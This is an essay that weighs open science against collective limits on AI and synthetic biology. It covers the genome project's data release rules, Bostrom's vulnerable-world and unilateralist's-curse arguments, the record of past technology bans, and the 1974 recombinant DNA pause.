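# The case for collectively restricting some AI and synthetic biology technologies instead of developing them openly

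## How open science works, and what it means to restrict a technology

Open science is the practice of publishing research results, and increasingly the data and code behind them, so that anyone can check them and build on them. Much of academic research and software follows a rule called open by default, under which people release what they make, including papers and trained AI models, unless someone shows a reason not to. Molecular biologists departed from this rule in 1974, when they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms and their parts) and AI have since revived the question of when, if ever, a society should decide not to develop or release a technology openly.

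Any answer has to start from what openness does for science, since a limit gives up some of it.

### What openness does

Scientists own very little of what they discover. Their reward is credit, which they get by publishing first, so a discovery they keep secret brings them no reward. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues recount in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) how Henry Oldenburg's *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, founded in 1665, gave scientists a formal way to announce a discovery and settle who had made it. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues describe this system of credit as an economy in which researchers put in effort and receive priority and reputation.

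The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, gave the classic account of the rules behind this arrangement. He inferred four norms from what scientists praise and what they condemn:

- Universalism. The truth of a claim does not depend on the nationality, race, class or character of the person who makes it, and scientific careers are open to anyone with the ability.
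- "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks and meant in the sense of common ownership. Findings belong to the community, the discoverer keeps only the credit, and secrecy is the opposite of what the norm requires.
- Disinterestedness. Scientists answer to other experts who can test their work, so honesty pays whatever their private motives.
- Organized skepticism. Scientists suspend judgement until the evidence is in, and no subject is exempt from their scrutiny.

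Scientists break these standards. Merton's example was the First World War, when eminent researchers on both sides dismissed the enemy's science as fraudulent or second-rate. He also thought fraud was almost absent from science. He credited this to scrutiny by fellow experts, since he saw no evidence that scientists were unusually upright. His view of fraud now looks too hopeful, because publishing a result exposes its errors only if someone checks it. Tomašev and colleagues point to a reproducibility crisis across many fields, in which prestige and money go to new, positive results and few people are paid to repeat earlier studies.

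Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, divide the benefits of openness into three mechanisms, which help show what a given limit takes away. Accessibility means that people can obtain the research. Verification means that they can check whether the researchers did what they describe, for instance by running the same code on the same data. Reuse means that they can use the data, code or methods in their own studies, and it accounts for most of the gain in speed.

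### Releasing the human genome overnight

The Human Genome Project, a public effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, tested how far reuse could go. Biologists then normally shared data when they published a paper, and the project's American funders allowed six months. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had worked on the genome of a nematode worm, proposed that laboratories put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters online, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to public databases at once. Their proposal became the core of the Bermuda Principles.

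*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the mostly practical reasons for releasing DNA sequence data daily. Laboratories in several countries had to see each other's progress to avoid duplicating work and to catch mistakes. Daily release also kept the big sequencing centres from exploiting the data before anyone else could, and it undercut patents on raw genes because a sequence already public no longer counts as new.

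Maynard Olson, a leading genome mapper, boycotted the meeting and argued that a laboratory needs more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine is running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams objected in *Science* to requiring every laboratory to release its data nightly, before anyone had reviewed it. In both objections, Merton's norm of sharing conflicts with his norm of scrutiny, because scientists who share data sooner have less time to check it.

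The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, settled the matter by writing the principles into their grants in 1996. Morgan, who organised the meeting for the Trust, recalls in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (2011) that staying in the sequencing "club" required agreeing to the principles. Even so, Maxson Jones and colleagues found that some centres still lagged behind the rule in 1997, releasing data only every three months.

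Celera, a commercial rival led by Venter, provided an unusually good test of whether the openness mattered. It published its own draft of the genome in 2001. For up to two years it held 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, under contract terms that let academics use the data freely for non-commercial research but made companies pay for access and negotiate licences for any products. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compared these genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009 the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and about 3% of them featured in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%.

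Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased once the restriction ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer did worse than genes it held briefly. The estimates stayed at roughly the same size, a loss of 20 to 30% in later research and products, which is large for a mild and short-lived restriction. Competition from Celera may have sped up the sequencing of the entire genome, but Williams did not try to measure that, so the estimates don't show the company's overall effect.

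### Machine learning: shared code and public contests

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, took open practice further than most fields. Its researchers post papers as preprints, public versions that appear before peer review, and often put the code and data online too. Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that the field moves fast because of the combination of sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing in public challenges. In a challenge, competitors work on a common dataset, and a public leaderboard ranks them by a numerical measure of success. The best-known example is the ImageNet image classification contest, where a win in 2012 turned the field towards deep learning, the method behind today's AI models.

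When all three habits are in place, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility", and he describes the papers as little more than press releases for the code and data. Reproducing results is considerably harder elsewhere. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large check of published studies in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced.

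Donoho goes further and claims that these habits, more than deep learning itself, produced the recent progress in AI. His evidence is that public challenges had already driven large improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech with older methods. This makes it plausible that openness helped a great deal, but it is hard to tell how much. Computing power and investment grew enormously over the same years, as Donoho also says, and nobody has a comparison as clean as the one between Celera's genes and the rest. The field was also less open than its reputation suggests. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), only a third of researchers shared their data, and even fewer shared their code.

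Many people in the field nonetheless support openness on principle. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told Elon Musk in an argument on Twitter that research must be "correct and reproducible" to qualify as science, which requires publishing it in detail. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) interprets the remark as restating Merton's norms in a field where companies now do much of the research.

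Companies also have secrets to keep, so the word "open" can mean different things in AI. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Open weights means that the developer publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, but the developer may keep the rest private. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) notes that many models released as "open" come with restrictions on certain uses or without their training code, and that there is no consensus on what the term means.

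### Five points at which a limit can act

Research can be closed off for safety or for profit, and it can be hard to tell from outside which reason applies. Safety concerns usually begin with dual-use work, which can be used for both good and harm. Taken literally, that covers most of science, so regulators use a narrower category. The NIH uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for life sciences research whose results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety.

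A collective restriction is a limit that a profession, an industry, a group of funders or several states adopt together, whereas a company that decides by itself to keep a model private is withholding it. The Bermuda Principles were also a collective rule, but they required openness. A group agreed on them, and its funders enforced them on members who would have preferred a different rule.

Such a limit can apply at five points in the life of a technology. Merton did not have bans in mind, so the match with his norms is approximate.

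| Where the limit acts | What changes | Norm it suspends | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Nobody runs the experiment or builds the system | Organized skepticism: one question becomes off limits | Scientists by agreement, universities, legislatures, states by treaty |
| Funding it | The work stays legal but loses its money | Universalism: who may pursue the question depends on who pays | Public funders, charities, investors |
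| Publishing it | The work goes ahead but some results or methods stay private | "Communism", and outside checking along with it | Authors, journals, preprint servers, universities, governments |
| Giving access to its products | Only approved people can use the data, code or model | Universalism: use depends on who is asking | Data repositories, companies, regulators |
| Timing the release | Everyone gets everything, but later | "Communism", for as long as the delay lasts | Laboratories, companies, journals, funders |

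The most complete kind of restriction limits the research itself, usually through a moratorium, which is an agreed temporary halt to one kind of work. This leaves no results to leak, but also none for other researchers to verify or reuse.

Funding conditions bind only those who receive the funding. The Wellcome Trust and the NIH could bind nearly everyone who sequenced human DNA for the public project because they paid for nearly all of the sequencing. By contrast, the American rules on dual-use research of concern that Smith and Sandbrink described in 2022 covered 15 agents and toxins, and only at institutions with federal funding.

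Limits on publishing are meant to address information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. The bluntest example is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all information on nuclear weapons "restricted data" until the government formally declassified it. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes a milder approach for biology, in which universities and journals would review sensitive manuscripts before submission and work out with funders and security agencies when to cut or delay particular details. Preprints make this harder because authors can bypass journals. In one survey that Smith and Sandbrink cite, 68% of preprint servers screened papers at all before making them public.

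Most compromises between openness and restriction concern access. Structured access means letting people use a model or dataset through a controlled service without giving them a copy, so that the provider can monitor use and cut it off. Medical research has long handled patient records in a similar way. In Britain, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds records from general practices, screens applicants and reviews their study plans before granting access. Results can still be verified under such rules. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would let a team meet its disclosure standard by sharing a model's weights or test records with vetted researchers who try to replicate the result. Vetting is the difficult part. Smith and Sandbrink warn that judging applicants by their institution's track record may conflict with fair access to scientific findings.

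Delaying release looks like the mildest restriction. In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, by size or by group of users, and watches for harm between steps. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also allows a team to register that it is withholding material, give its reasons, and release the material once the risk has fallen. But a delay gives people who already have access a head start, which the genome project's daily data releases were partly meant to prevent.

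### The exceptions that governments have agreed to

The closest thing to an international rule on open science is the Recommendation on Open Science by UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education and science. UNESCO describes it as the first international standard-setting instrument on the subject, and 193 countries adopted it. It is not binding on states. Its default is that publications, data, software, source code and hardware designs should be available to everyone free of charge, "immediately or as quickly as possible", regardless of nationality, income or career stage.

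Paragraph 8 sets out the exceptions. Access should be "as open as possible", and any restriction has to be proportionate and justified, which puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict. The acceptable grounds form a closed list:

- human rights, national security, legal process and public order
- confidentiality, privacy, personal information and respect for the human subjects of a study
- intellectual property
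- sacred and secret indigenous knowledge
- rare, threatened or endangered species

The list does not name dual-use risk. Deliberate misuse fits fairly easily under national security, but laboratory accidents fit less well. Someone who wanted to restrict research because of the risk of accidents would have to argue from public order or human rights.

Where full openness is impossible, UNESCO recommends "mediated access" systems that share as much as they can, and it allows sharing with specific users under criteria that local, national or regional authorities define. It also accepts that the case for a restriction can change over time, so closed data may later be opened and open data may later be restricted. People who work on open AI are less settled on whether openness should be the default. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports discussions in which participants disagreed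 over whether openness is an end or a means, and whether it should be mandatory or conditional.

UNESCO's test applies to access, so it covers the last three of the five points: publishing, access to products and timing. Paragraph 8 has no test for refusing to fund an experiment or deciding that nobody should run it.

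## The general argument for collective limits, and the main objections

Supporters of collective limits sometimes want to go further than UNESCO's exceptions and agree that nobody should produce a result at all. Their argument has taken many forms since the atomic bomb, but most versions share four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some technologies could let many different actors cause harm on a massive scale, deliberately or by accident.
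2. Nobody can take back a release. Once other people hold copies of a design, a dataset or a trained model, its makers can't recall them.
3. Trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. With some technologies, the first serious error may be unrecoverable.
4. One actor's restraint is useless if another actor releases the same thing.
5. Therefore, limits on such technologies have to be collective.

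The argument's four premises do not strictly prove that collective limits are justified. Someone could accept all four and still think that no limit would hold, or that enforcing one would do more damage than the technology. Critics mostly raise these two objections, so the case for limits depends largely on what they can achieve and how much harm they would do.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

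*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) is the best-known popular version of the argument. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared the weapons of the 20th century with three newer technologies: genetics, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually needed large facilities. Joy expected the newer technologies to require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that knowledge alone would be enough. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

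He also worried that an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. It worried him too that companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Governments had developed the old weapons in their own laboratories, which made those weapons easier to keep separate from civilian work.

Joy rejected the idea of building defences because he thought they would arrive too late and be as dangerous as the things they defended against. That left relinquishment, his term for giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The United States had reasoned that biological weapons take enormous effort to create but are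 then easy for others to copy.

The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, and the convention still has no body to enforce it. Joy accepted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with large civilian markets, and that it would require people to give up some privacy and companies to give up some of their secrets.

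The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, replied later in 2000 that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Another reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Joy's forecasts also have a mixed record. A quarter of a century later, nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines he discussed at length, which suggests that it is hard even for a well-informed engineer to identify the right technology to restrict.

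### Bostrom on hazardous information and black balls

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm, and three of its categories matter for deciding what to withhold. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general concept, which may be all a skilled developer needs. Even the news that something is possible can help a rival, who then knows that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard comes from pointing out facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a warning can narrow the search.

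A limit that deals with one of these harms can miss the others. If a journal cuts the methods from a paper, it removes the data but still publishes the idea. Defending a paper on the grounds that everything in it was already public answers the worry about data, but not the one about attention. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He does not try to estimate how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information.

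In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the larger claim by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

Bostrom illustrates the idea with nuclear physics. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which he attributes only to luck. He imagines that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not then have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Other scientists would have discovered it anyway.

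The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states see their security at stake.
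- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He distinguishes four ways it could happen.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration | What would prevent it |
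|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with the motive are enough | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make | Intercepting almost every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to use a destructive capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Binding agreements between states |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Rules that every state adopts |
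| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intends | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Finding the risk before going ahead |

Type 1 matches the premises best. Its danger depends on both how easy the destruction is to cause and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a project that five semi-skilled people could complete in a year. Civilisation would probably survive if the project produced one small nuclear bomb, but if it produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, one successful group would be enough to devastate it. This is why biology features so heavily in the argument. In a Type 0 case, a collective decision gives no protection by itself, because the actors would all mistakenly agree to go ahead.

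Bostrom thinks that halting technology in general would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, though he supports giving up some particularly dangerous directions. The two general remedies he sees remaining are extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if this cost $140 a year per person, it would take less than 1% of the world's income.

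Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He doesn't decide whether the benefits of such measures outweigh these dangers. He also leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is very hard to test, because we would expect a long run of harmless inventions whether a catastrophic technology is impossible or just undiscovered. The paper is most useful as a description of what a dangerous technology would have to look like, which people can compare with particular cases.

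### Suleyman on containment

Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar apply the argument to AI and synthetic biology together in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. They treat the two technologies as one wave because almost everything in the human world depends on either intelligence or life, and because progress in each speeds up the other. They argue that both give small actors disproportionate power, improve very quickly, have a very wide range of uses and can increasingly act without human direction.

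In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar argue for containment, the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology. They doubt that anyone can achieve it, because almost every important technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread widely. Their first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". They also think that doing without the new technologies could be disastrous, given problems such as climate change and ageing populations, and they accept that enforcement could itself become oppressive. Penguin, the book's publisher, describes the choice as one between the harms of "unchecked openness" and "the threat of overbearing surveillance". Suleyman and Bhaskar look for a narrow path between them.

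Reviewers found the book's warning more convincing than its remedies. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology called the policy proposals its most provocative and problematic part, though a reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly thought the book overstated the threat from both technologies.

Suleyman has since moved towards containing AI through how it is designed. In November 2025 he set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft and published an essay calling for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people and stay within set limits. He still wrote that AI needs containing. But the book's reasoning implies that one company building its own systems carefully won't be enough if competitors don't do the same.

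### How the most optimistic judgement decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the premise about one actor's restraint doesn't require anyone to be reckless or malicious. They imagine a group of people who all care about the common good, each of whom could take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery or releasing a modified organism. Each person estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, most of them will see that and hold back, but it still happens if just one person overestimates its value by enough.

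The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since every other participant thought the item was worth less.

The calculation is short. Let *p* be the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful release to be safe, so the chance that this actor holds back is 1 − *p*. If *N* actors make their errors independently, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one release is therefore

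P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p*, each actor's chance of making the mistake, is 5%, the risk that at least one actor makes it is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, with ten actors and 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, with fifty. The risk passes 50% at 14 actors. With fifty actors, keeping the risk to 5% would require a *p* of about 0.1%.

In the full model, each estimate equals the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution. An actor has a 5% chance of getting the sign wrong when the true value is about 1.6 standard deviations below zero, so the example above describes a clearly bad idea. The risk is higher in borderline cases. At one standard deviation below zero, a single actor gets the sign wrong 16% of the time, and with four actors the odds of release are about even.

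However, real actors don't make independent errors, because they read the same papers, train in the same laboratories and consult the same experts. If their errors were identical, fifty actors would be no more dangerous than one, because either all of them would be wrong or none would. Real errors are presumably somewhere between independent and identical. The middle column of this table uses the same formula, but with a correlation of 0.5 between any two actors' errors.

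| Actors who could release | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 47% | 5% |

So the curse is weaker than the simple formula suggests, but it doesn't go away. Shared errors also make majority voting less effective as a remedy. If ten actors with independent errors voted on the release and required six in favour, they would approve a harmful release about three times in a million. If their errors always coincided, they would approve it 5% of the time, as often as one actor deciding alone.

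The formula also uses the same *p* for everyone, but in practice some actors are much less careful than others. One actor with a 90% chance of releasing makes the overall risk at least 90%, however careful the rest are. A limit that only careful laboratories accept therefore does little to reduce the risk.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence and reasoning, or defer to the group. They can also discount their own optimism without consulting anyone, by estimating what the step is worth given that everyone else would decline to take it. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, an actor who knows that one other person could also act should go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four actors in total,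 the threshold rises to 1.

The historical examples are mixed. In 1859, Thomas Austin, a grazier, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, as many other people could have done, and they became the country's most hated pest. In the late 1970s, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which the four governments thought to know it had all kept secret. The staff believed that secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether they were wrong.

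The same mathematics can also favour acting alone. If a step is beneficial, having many independent actors makes it more likely that one of them will take it despite the others' doubts. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action on the whole. The opposite problem arises when any one member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council. A collective limit that needs unanimous consent to lift would have this problem, and would probably outlast its usefulness.

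### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Kurzweil's reply to Joy has a more general form, the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom proposed in 2009 that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, a ban can only delay those capabilities.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, compares the conjecture with the record of past bans. Some attempts failed badly. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but code was too easy to move across borders. Decades of global drug enforcement did far more to reduce scientific research on the drugs than to reduce their use. When Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos,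 private funders and individual states paid for it instead, and the field continued.

Other attempts worked, at least so far. States agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before anyone had used them in battle. A 1977 convention prohibits military weather modification, and nobody has a militarily useful version of it. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. In a 2022 essay on slowing down AI, the AI researcher Katja Grace lists human cloning, human genetic modification and geoengineering among the potentially valuable technologies that people have largely declined to pursue.

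These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because few people wanted to clone themselves and military weather modification didn't work well. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to succeed when few people want the technology, when it needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when the incentives are strong, when many parties are involved, or when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. None of the bans he considers was completely effective.

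By these tests, AI is a mixed case. Demand for it is very high, which counts against a ban. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but a finished model is a file that people can copy as easily as encryption software. Synthetic biology needs far less equipment, which is also getting cheaper.

Sandberg also finds that research and commercial development are easier to restrict than use. Researchers mostly work in the open, for institutions that obey the law, and they need funding and a good reputation. For example, American secrecy orders on patents reduced later inventions and commercial products even after the government lifted them. Celera's temporary restrictions on its genes had a similar effect. Restrictions can therefore slow a field down, which is a reason to choose carefully which fields to restrict.

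Delay can be worthwhile even if the conjecture is correct, because the conjecture doesn't determine when a capability will arrive or what other technologies will exist by then. For example, a vaccine that is available before a disease emerges is much more useful than one that comes ten years later.

### What defenders, citizens and critics lose

Restricting a method to keep it from one attacker may leave everyone less safe if it also keeps the method from a thousand honest researchers. People who protect the public need much of the same knowledge as people who threaten it. Vaccine developers study pathogens, and security engineers study attacks. In a footnote to his discussion of dangerous biology, Bostrom accepts that research in the field also brings better treatments and a better understanding of society's weaknesses.

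How much openness helps defenders depends on how quickly they can use what they learn. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Developing a vaccine, testing it and getting it to billions of people takes much longer, so publishing a biological weakness can help an attacker well before it helps anyone else. Structured access can also give defenders what they need without opening it to everyone, if the vetting works. Bostrom's attention hazard is harder to avoid, because the more precisely defenders discuss a weakness in public, the more they help attackers.

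The staff of *The Progressive* objected instead to the power that secrecy gives. If only a government or a few companies may hold certain knowledge, they gain an advantage over everyone else, and outsiders can't check whether safety is the real reason for the secrecy. Bostrom's own framework illustrates the problem. He notes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower imposing its will on the rest would in theory be enough to stabilise the world, though many people would consider that a catastrophe too.

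The complaint that limits concentrate power is a strong objection to secret programmes and selective access, because the few organisations that do the research and control who sees it gain a great deal of power. It is a weaker objection to a public moratorium that binds governments and large companies too, because if everyone agrees not to do the research, nobody gains power from it. A moratorium still needs inspectors, though, and inspectors have power. Joy responded by asking for more transparency from laboratories and companies, along with protection for their trade secrets.

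Secrecy also removes critics. The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose theories and others try to refute them, which is close to Merton's norm of organised skepticism. The physicist David Deutsch, in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, applied this idea to survival. He argued that dangers are problems people don't yet know how to solve, and that nobody can predict which discovery will solve them. In his view, slowing the growth of knowledge is therefore dangerous in itself, because a society that restricts inquiry may be destroyed by something it would otherwise have understood in time.

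Nuclear history offers some support for the objection that secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Scientists predicted that Castle Bravo, a secret American test in 1954, would produce an explosion of about 6 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one component of the fuel would not contribute, a mistake that more reviewers might have caught. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, poisoning people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

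But the mistake came to light through the explosion itself, and according to the argument for limits, the worst technologies don't allow that kind of learning. Bostrom points out that physicists on the wartime bomb project had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. That calculation was correct, but if the error had been there instead, nobody would have been left to learn from it. Popper's politics also fit badly with releasing everything. He favoured reform in small steps because people can notice and correct small mistakes, and an irreversible release with global effects is not a small step. Deutsch's point is stronger against broad restrictions, since nobody knows what a whole field will discover, than against a narrow limit on one experiment whose danger is already understood. It is weaker still if critics can argue in public about whether the limit is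 justified.

### Too early or too late

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change its course easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they do know, users and whole industries depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. Sandberg adds that the people with the most to lose rarely know about a technology while they could still influence it.

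Early judgements about technologies do go wrong. When Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop stealth aircraft.

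Bostrom argues that waiting until a danger is obvious may leave too little time to act. International agreements take years or decades to negotiate, and so does building the means to enforce them, but protection could be needed within days of the danger becoming obvious. It could even be needed before then, if people go on denying the danger or if nobody can explain it publicly without spreading the hazard.

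The dilemma is less severe for some technologies. Sandberg thinks people can judge a technology early when the risk follows from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Experiments that make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily also carry an obvious risk. The biologists who want to prevent mirror life, which doesn't exist yet, are relying on this kind of judgement.

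Another way to ease the dilemma is to make early limits easy to reverse. A moratorium with an end date, or one that lapses unless its members renew it, does less harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. That doesn't help when a limit comes too late, because releases can't be reversed in the same way. This difference gives people some reason to err towards restriction when they are very unsure and the possible harm is extreme. The strength of that reason depends on how much harm the delay would do, which in medicine can include deaths.

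### Speeding up protection first

Most of these objections concern stopping a technology or keeping it secret, and neither is the main method of differential technology development. As Bostrom originally proposed it in 2002, the principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. It is compatible with the completion conjecture, because the order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually.

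Sandberg concentrates on the accelerating half and distinguishes three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that require a code.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the harm it does. Vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses would be an example.
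- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

Solar power also shows that deliberate acceleration can work. Governments and companies kept investing while it was uncompetitive, and the price of panels fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. Cryptographers are now similarly trying to replace today's encryption before quantum computers can break it. In synthetic biology, Sandberg suggests improving the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. For AI, the equivalent is developing reliable ways to make powerful systems safe before they arrive.

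Funding protective technologies is also politically easier than cutting funding for dangerous ones, because scientists resist cuts but welcome new money. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse here, since a single funder can pay for a useful protective technology even if no other funder sees its value.

But this approach requires knowing which technologies are protective, which raises Collingridge's problem again. Sandberg expects it to work best for simple technologies that act directly on a known danger, and worst for general-purpose ones. AI is extremely general-purpose, and research that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful and so speed up its adoption. Protective technology also has to be used properly. For example, the American military may have set the codes on some nuclear weapons to all zeros because it resented the locks.

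The approach also leaves some need for limits. Bostrom points out that it offers no solution where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or where attackers keep the advantage even when both technologies are mature. In those cases, speeding up defensive work only narrows the gap, and someone still has to restrict the offensive technology.

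## Recombinant DNA: the pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Their colleagues stopped, and the following February many of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on rules for resuming the work. People worried about new technologies have called for another Asilomar ever since. The episode is a useful test of the argument for collective limits because we now have half a century of evidence about how dangerous the experiments were.

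### One cancelled experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed account. Fredrickson was director of the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and issued the rules that eventually resulted from these events.

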